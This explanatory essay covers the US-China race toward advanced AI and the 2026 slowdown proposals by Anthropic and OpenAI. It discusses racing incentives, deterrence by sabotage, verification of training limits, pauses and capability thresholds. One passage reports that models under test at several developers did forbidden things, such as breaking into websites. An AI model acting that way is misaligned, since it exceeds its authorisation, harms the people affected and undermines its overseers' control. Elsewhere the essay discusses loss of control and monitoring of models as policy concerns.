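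Supporters also respond to concerns about safety. Aschenbrenner argued that a leading country could use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. A country with a twelve-month lead, for example, could pause for six months and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead could not. Other supporters say that researchers need to study very capable systems, and may need the systems' help, to learn how to control them. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

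Rendall and colleagues doubt several steps in Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war, then persuade China to accept its safety rules or disarm it without unacceptable losses. American leaders would also have to want to use their lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. Another weakness is that American haste could make China hurry too, in which case the United States could take more risks without lengthening its lead.

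### Why racing may not serve the racer

*Against racing to AGI* is a useful test because it at first grants all four assumptions and considers only each country's self-interest. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. A country that wins the race could still lose control of its AGI, or a small group at home could use the AGI to seize power. Rivals might start a war to stop that country. Rapid disruption could also weaken institutions until they collapsed, or people might gradually hand over decisions to AI until they no longer controlled their societies.

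These dangers have different causes, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. If each independently had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in the first two rows of the table below. They say that only the order of the numbers matters. The last two rows add an illustrative expected loss of 2, which falls on both countries if either of them races:

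| One country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, with the shared loss | 2 | 0 |
| Hold back, with the shared loss | 3 | −2 |

Racing is better without the loss, whatever the rival does. With the loss, a country does better by holding back if there is more than a two-in-three chance that its rival will hold back too. This is close to their own conclusion. They accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and think each country can influence what the other does.

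They also question whether the winner could dominate everyone else, since spies might steal the technology before it made much difference. Abiri similarly argues that AI spreads quickly, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But that comparison dates from early 2025, and a small gap in test scores could still become a large gap in power if AI starts to improve itself rapidly.

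Nuclear weapons may matter more than the size of the gap in AI. China does not have to match American AI to avoid conquest if it can still destroy American cities. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a perfect missile defence. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. If Fearon is right, applications plus a nuclear deterrent would be a fairly good substitute for AGI, even for a country that has fallen behind. Otherwise, applications would do little to protect a country whose rival had AGI, even if they had greatly strengthened its economy.

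### How a mistaken belief can start a race

In the lower half of the table, both countries can prefer mutual restraint and still end up racing. Suppose each has a 90% chance of holding back, but American leaders come to believe that China's chance is only 50%. Their best choice is then to race. China sees the United States racing and races too, which seems to confirm the Americans' belief.

Rendall and colleagues warn that China "may feel compelled" to race if the American story takes hold. They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public and benefit from policies that favour speed. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a precedent. American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had helped to show that the Soviet Union had only a handful, but the United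 States was already expanding its own force.

The United States could also make the opposite mistake and hold back because it wrongly believed that China was doing so. The harm would depend on the value when behind, so people who expect a decisive advantage fear this mistake more. They may demand more proof of Chinese intentions than any government could provide.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of sabotage might keep countries from racing even if they don't trust each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and escalating if necessary to strikes on data centres. A state that expected sabotage would have little reason to make the bid.

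In the upper half of the table, a country that races alone gets 4 instead of 3. If sabotage had more than a 25% chance of reducing that 4 to nothing, the country would do better to hold back. The threat of sabotage could therefore deter it even if sabotage were not certain to work, at least if one ignores the danger of war.

Critics doubt that it would work even that well. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their 2025 reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they think either might risk war if it saw its rival's AI improving itself rapidly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

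Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists. A state must therefore judge from outside how close its rival is, and it could easily strike too late or attack a project that was no threat. The prospect of sabotage also gives each country a reason to hide and disperse its computers, which would make it harder to reassure others.

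### The US-China dialogue

The two governments have begun to talk about some of these dangers. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue. *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (South China Morning Post, 2026) says both were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

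Later that month the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese call it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. But days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

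After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

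None of this limits how capable either country's AI may become, and Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Its main value may be in preventing accidents and correcting mistaken beliefs. Former American officials made a similar case for the talks in July. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports their view that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

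### What each side could check

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult because the same drone can wait for an officer's approval or attack without it, and the difference may be a few lines of software. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds would satisfy the agreement's wording but exercise little control. The incident channel has a similar weakness, since each country learns only what the other chooses to report.

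A limit on large training runs would be easier to verify, because they require enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Satellite images can show large data centres, but not what the computers inside are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would check whether the snapshots from a random sample of chips matched the training their owner had declared. If a country used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

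That calculation works only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips. Smuggled chips would be missing from the list, and chips that China makes for itself might be too. American export controls slow China, but they also encourage it to build a chip industry that outsiders know less about, which could make a later agreement harder to verify. Better algorithms would weaken the limit over time, as they would the limits Aguirre proposes. Both governments would also have to let inspectors into some of their most valuable and secret facilities, at a time when American officials accuse China of stealing AI technology.

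## The slowdown proposals of 2026

American and Chinese leaders have not agreed on any limit on AI capabilities. In 2026 some AI developers asked for limits themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic delayed part of their own work. Both already had strong AI on sale, so one of them might have said that it could wait.

### From the employees' letter to the Accord

In July employees of several frontier developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked for the means to slow AI development but not for a slowdown itself. More than 1,100 people had signed it by 28 July, nearly half of them from Anthropic. The signatories included company leaders: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and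 asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

The government was already holding back some models. According to Fortune, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Neither company acted by choice, so these cases provide little evidence about their incentives.

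On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors (recursive self-improvement) and that there had been a series of security incidents. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d’IA* reports that since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models under test did things their developers had not intended or had forbidden, such as breaking into websites.

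Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models show these problems, so he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what he wants companies to do with the time, including more testing and research into what happens inside a model.

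Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei said explicitly that training would continue throughout.

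Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis also expressed support. But Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

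OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to improve safety and security. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. But a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the leading models by late 2026. Anthropic also kept releasing models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's essay.

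On 29 September several developers, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised Trump that they would police themselves. Amodei later wrote that the Accord called for steps similar to embedded evaluators. Gan noted that it set no limit on the speed of AI development.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the last of these, a developer could not train or release a model above certain levels of capability until its safety and security had improved to match. He also announced what Anthropic was doing without a law:

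| Anthropic's step | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pre-training of its next model (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) | At least six weeks, from November to January | Sales of existing models; work on safety and security |
| Pause the general release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse | Sales of existing models |
| Keep each newly trained frontier model out of research on more capable ones | 14 days per model | Research with older models; safety work with the new one |

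Anthropic is using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and build better-protected computing systems, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tahiti Infos reports that the company had already reassigned dozens of people and planned to move more than 100 others.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week pause is a "very substantial" delay, because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic led its closest American rival by three months, six weeks would use up nearly half of that lead. It would use up about 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

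The delay looks smaller next to the speed of development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic did not stop completely, but even if it had stopped for six weeks, at double the speed it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before.

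The 14-day rule is meant for a future in which AI development is faster. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If a new generation of models takes 120 days to develop, a 14-day wait adds about 12% to that time. If AI cut the development time to 15 days, the same wait would nearly double it, and a 90-day wait would make each generation take seven times as long. The wait would slow development less if the previous model were almost as good at research, since developers could keep using it.

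### Who could check

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pre-training one set of models and be moving on to their later training, which also needs chips. It could then call an ordinary gap between projects a pause. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a blatant deception.

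There is some evidence that the delay is real. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in its S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that it had decided to delay pre-training a new model for more than a month, and listed this among the risks to investors. A company can face legal trouble for a false statement in an S-1, so even this critic believes that something changed.

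Embedded evaluators could do better than outsiders by comparing Anthropic's plans with what it trains, but they may not see enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a developer could satisfy a legal duty to assess risks with a report written only for the regulator.

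### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They argued that even a system that shares human intentions could slip out of human control if nobody could understand it. Their proposal would also require developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed each agreed level of capability.

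A limit of this kind needs a measure of capability. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests, and calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text consists of *N* pieces and the model gave the piece that actually came next a probability of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

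perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p_N*)^(−1/*N*).

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2, so lower is better.

Companies can split text into pieces differently, which makes their models' scores hard to compare. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single piece and scores 16. The other splits it into two pieces, gives each a probability of 1/4, and scores 4, although it predicts the word no better.

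Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The second problem could be serious for a limit based on perplexity, because a developer could make its model much better at solving problems without changing its score. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, but they come from its private code, so nobody else can verify them.

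For the first threshold, OpenAI wants developers to show that they can still monitor what their models are doing, which it says gets harder as models become more capable. It does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. It also says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future, and asks other developers to make the same commitment. Such a promise is hard to enforce because each company judges for itself whether people would stay in control.

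### Why they ask for common rules

OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it paused without knowing whether its rivals held themselves to comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cites this disadvantage as a reason for common standards, which would let a cautious developer avoid falling behind. Amodei had similarly promised that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both companies were describing the lack of assurance about rivals that puts a restrained developer at a disadvantage in the worked example.

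OpenAI matched the easiest step, promising to admit evaluators soon after Anthropic did. But rivals did not match each other's delays. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in the month OpenAI paused. Google, despite Hassabis's support for pacing, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wanted to slow down.

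If the companies agreed among themselves to delay new models, they could violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to jointly restrict what they offer customers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that the law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of an investigation may deter companies from testing safety jointly or sharing information, even when this would clearly be beneficial. If Congress sets the waiting period, the companies don't need to make an agreement.

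Common rules would not persuade Amodei to stop. In his second essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, because its benefits are so great, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what rivals do. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, better assurance about rivals could lead Anthropic to slow down but not to give up AGI.

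### Fear, the stock market and regulation

One explanation for these proposals is that the companies are afraid of losing control of their models. The summer's incidents gave them good reason to be, and Amodei was concerned before they happened. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Fear also explains why OpenAI would interrupt the training of its best models, even though doing so wouldn't help its sales.

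Others suspect a commercial motive because of the timing. By the time of the first essay, Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, which later raised a record $81 billion. A warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to escape control also advertises the product's power. Alberto mentions the view that the essay was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though he chooses to take Amodei at his word.

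*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of the delay. They closed 15.9% higher that day. But the index compiler MSCI was adding Anthropic to some of its stock indexes at the close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of what Amodei wrote. Investors could also have read about the delay in the S-1 a month earlier. The price rise is therefore poor evidence that the delay was a stunt, or that it cost Anthropic nothing.

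The listing may have influenced what Anthropic delayed more than whether it delayed anything. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, while the training run it postponed would have produced a model to sell only later. Still, Anthropic has made bigger sacrifices. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead.

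The third explanation is that the companies want rules that suit them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the accusation was convenient for the company's opponents and judged its leaders sincere. After the second essay, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam argued that large developers can afford many lawyers, and would end up writing the rules and shutting others out.

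Of the two main kinds of rule, a waiting period preserves the leader's advantage, while a capability threshold can eliminate it. Suppose the leader finishes a model in March and its nearest rival finishes a similar one in June. If each has to wait 90 days before using its model for research, the leader can start in June and the rival in September, so the lead is still three months. But if nobody may go beyond the capability level of these models until researchers learn to monitor them, and this takes until July, the rival catches up.

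Amodei asks for both. He also opposes letting a federal law override stricter state laws, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the rules. A company that mainly wanted regulation to protect it would probably want the opposite on state laws and liability. Anthropic may still expect to influence the details, and a mandatory 60 to 90 days would restrict its rivals far more than the 14 days it now imposes on itself.

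A company can have all of these motives at once. Fear seems to best explain why OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted work at all. Commercial interest better explains why the interruptions were short and products kept coming out.

### Danger, or good enough AI

OpenAI and Anthropic cited safety, security, misuse, or the danger that AI would improve faster than people could control it as reasons for delay. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop for a similar reason, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Neither company justified its delay by saying that existing or specialised AI was good enough.

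The companies used the success of present AI to argue for more of it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that AI was already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments, and in the next sentence called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, entered AI because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. Hassabis had once wanted to rely on specialised medical systems while researchers made general ones safe, but Amodei did not propose this.

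Existing models may still have made waiting less expensive. Anthropic could keep selling Fable 5.2, which led a widely used ranking, while it postponed training a successor. Customers had little reason to leave over a six-week delay to a model they had never seen. However, none of the companies has given this as a reason, and Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Amodei also called the delays "costly", according to Scripps News.

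Revenue from current models can pay for a delay only while those models remain competitive. If a rival is three months behind, a developer can wait six weeks and probably keep its customers, but after six months it would be selling the weaker product. The $81 billion from the listing could cover its costs for longer, though investors who bought shares in a leading AI developer presumably expect it to keep its lead.
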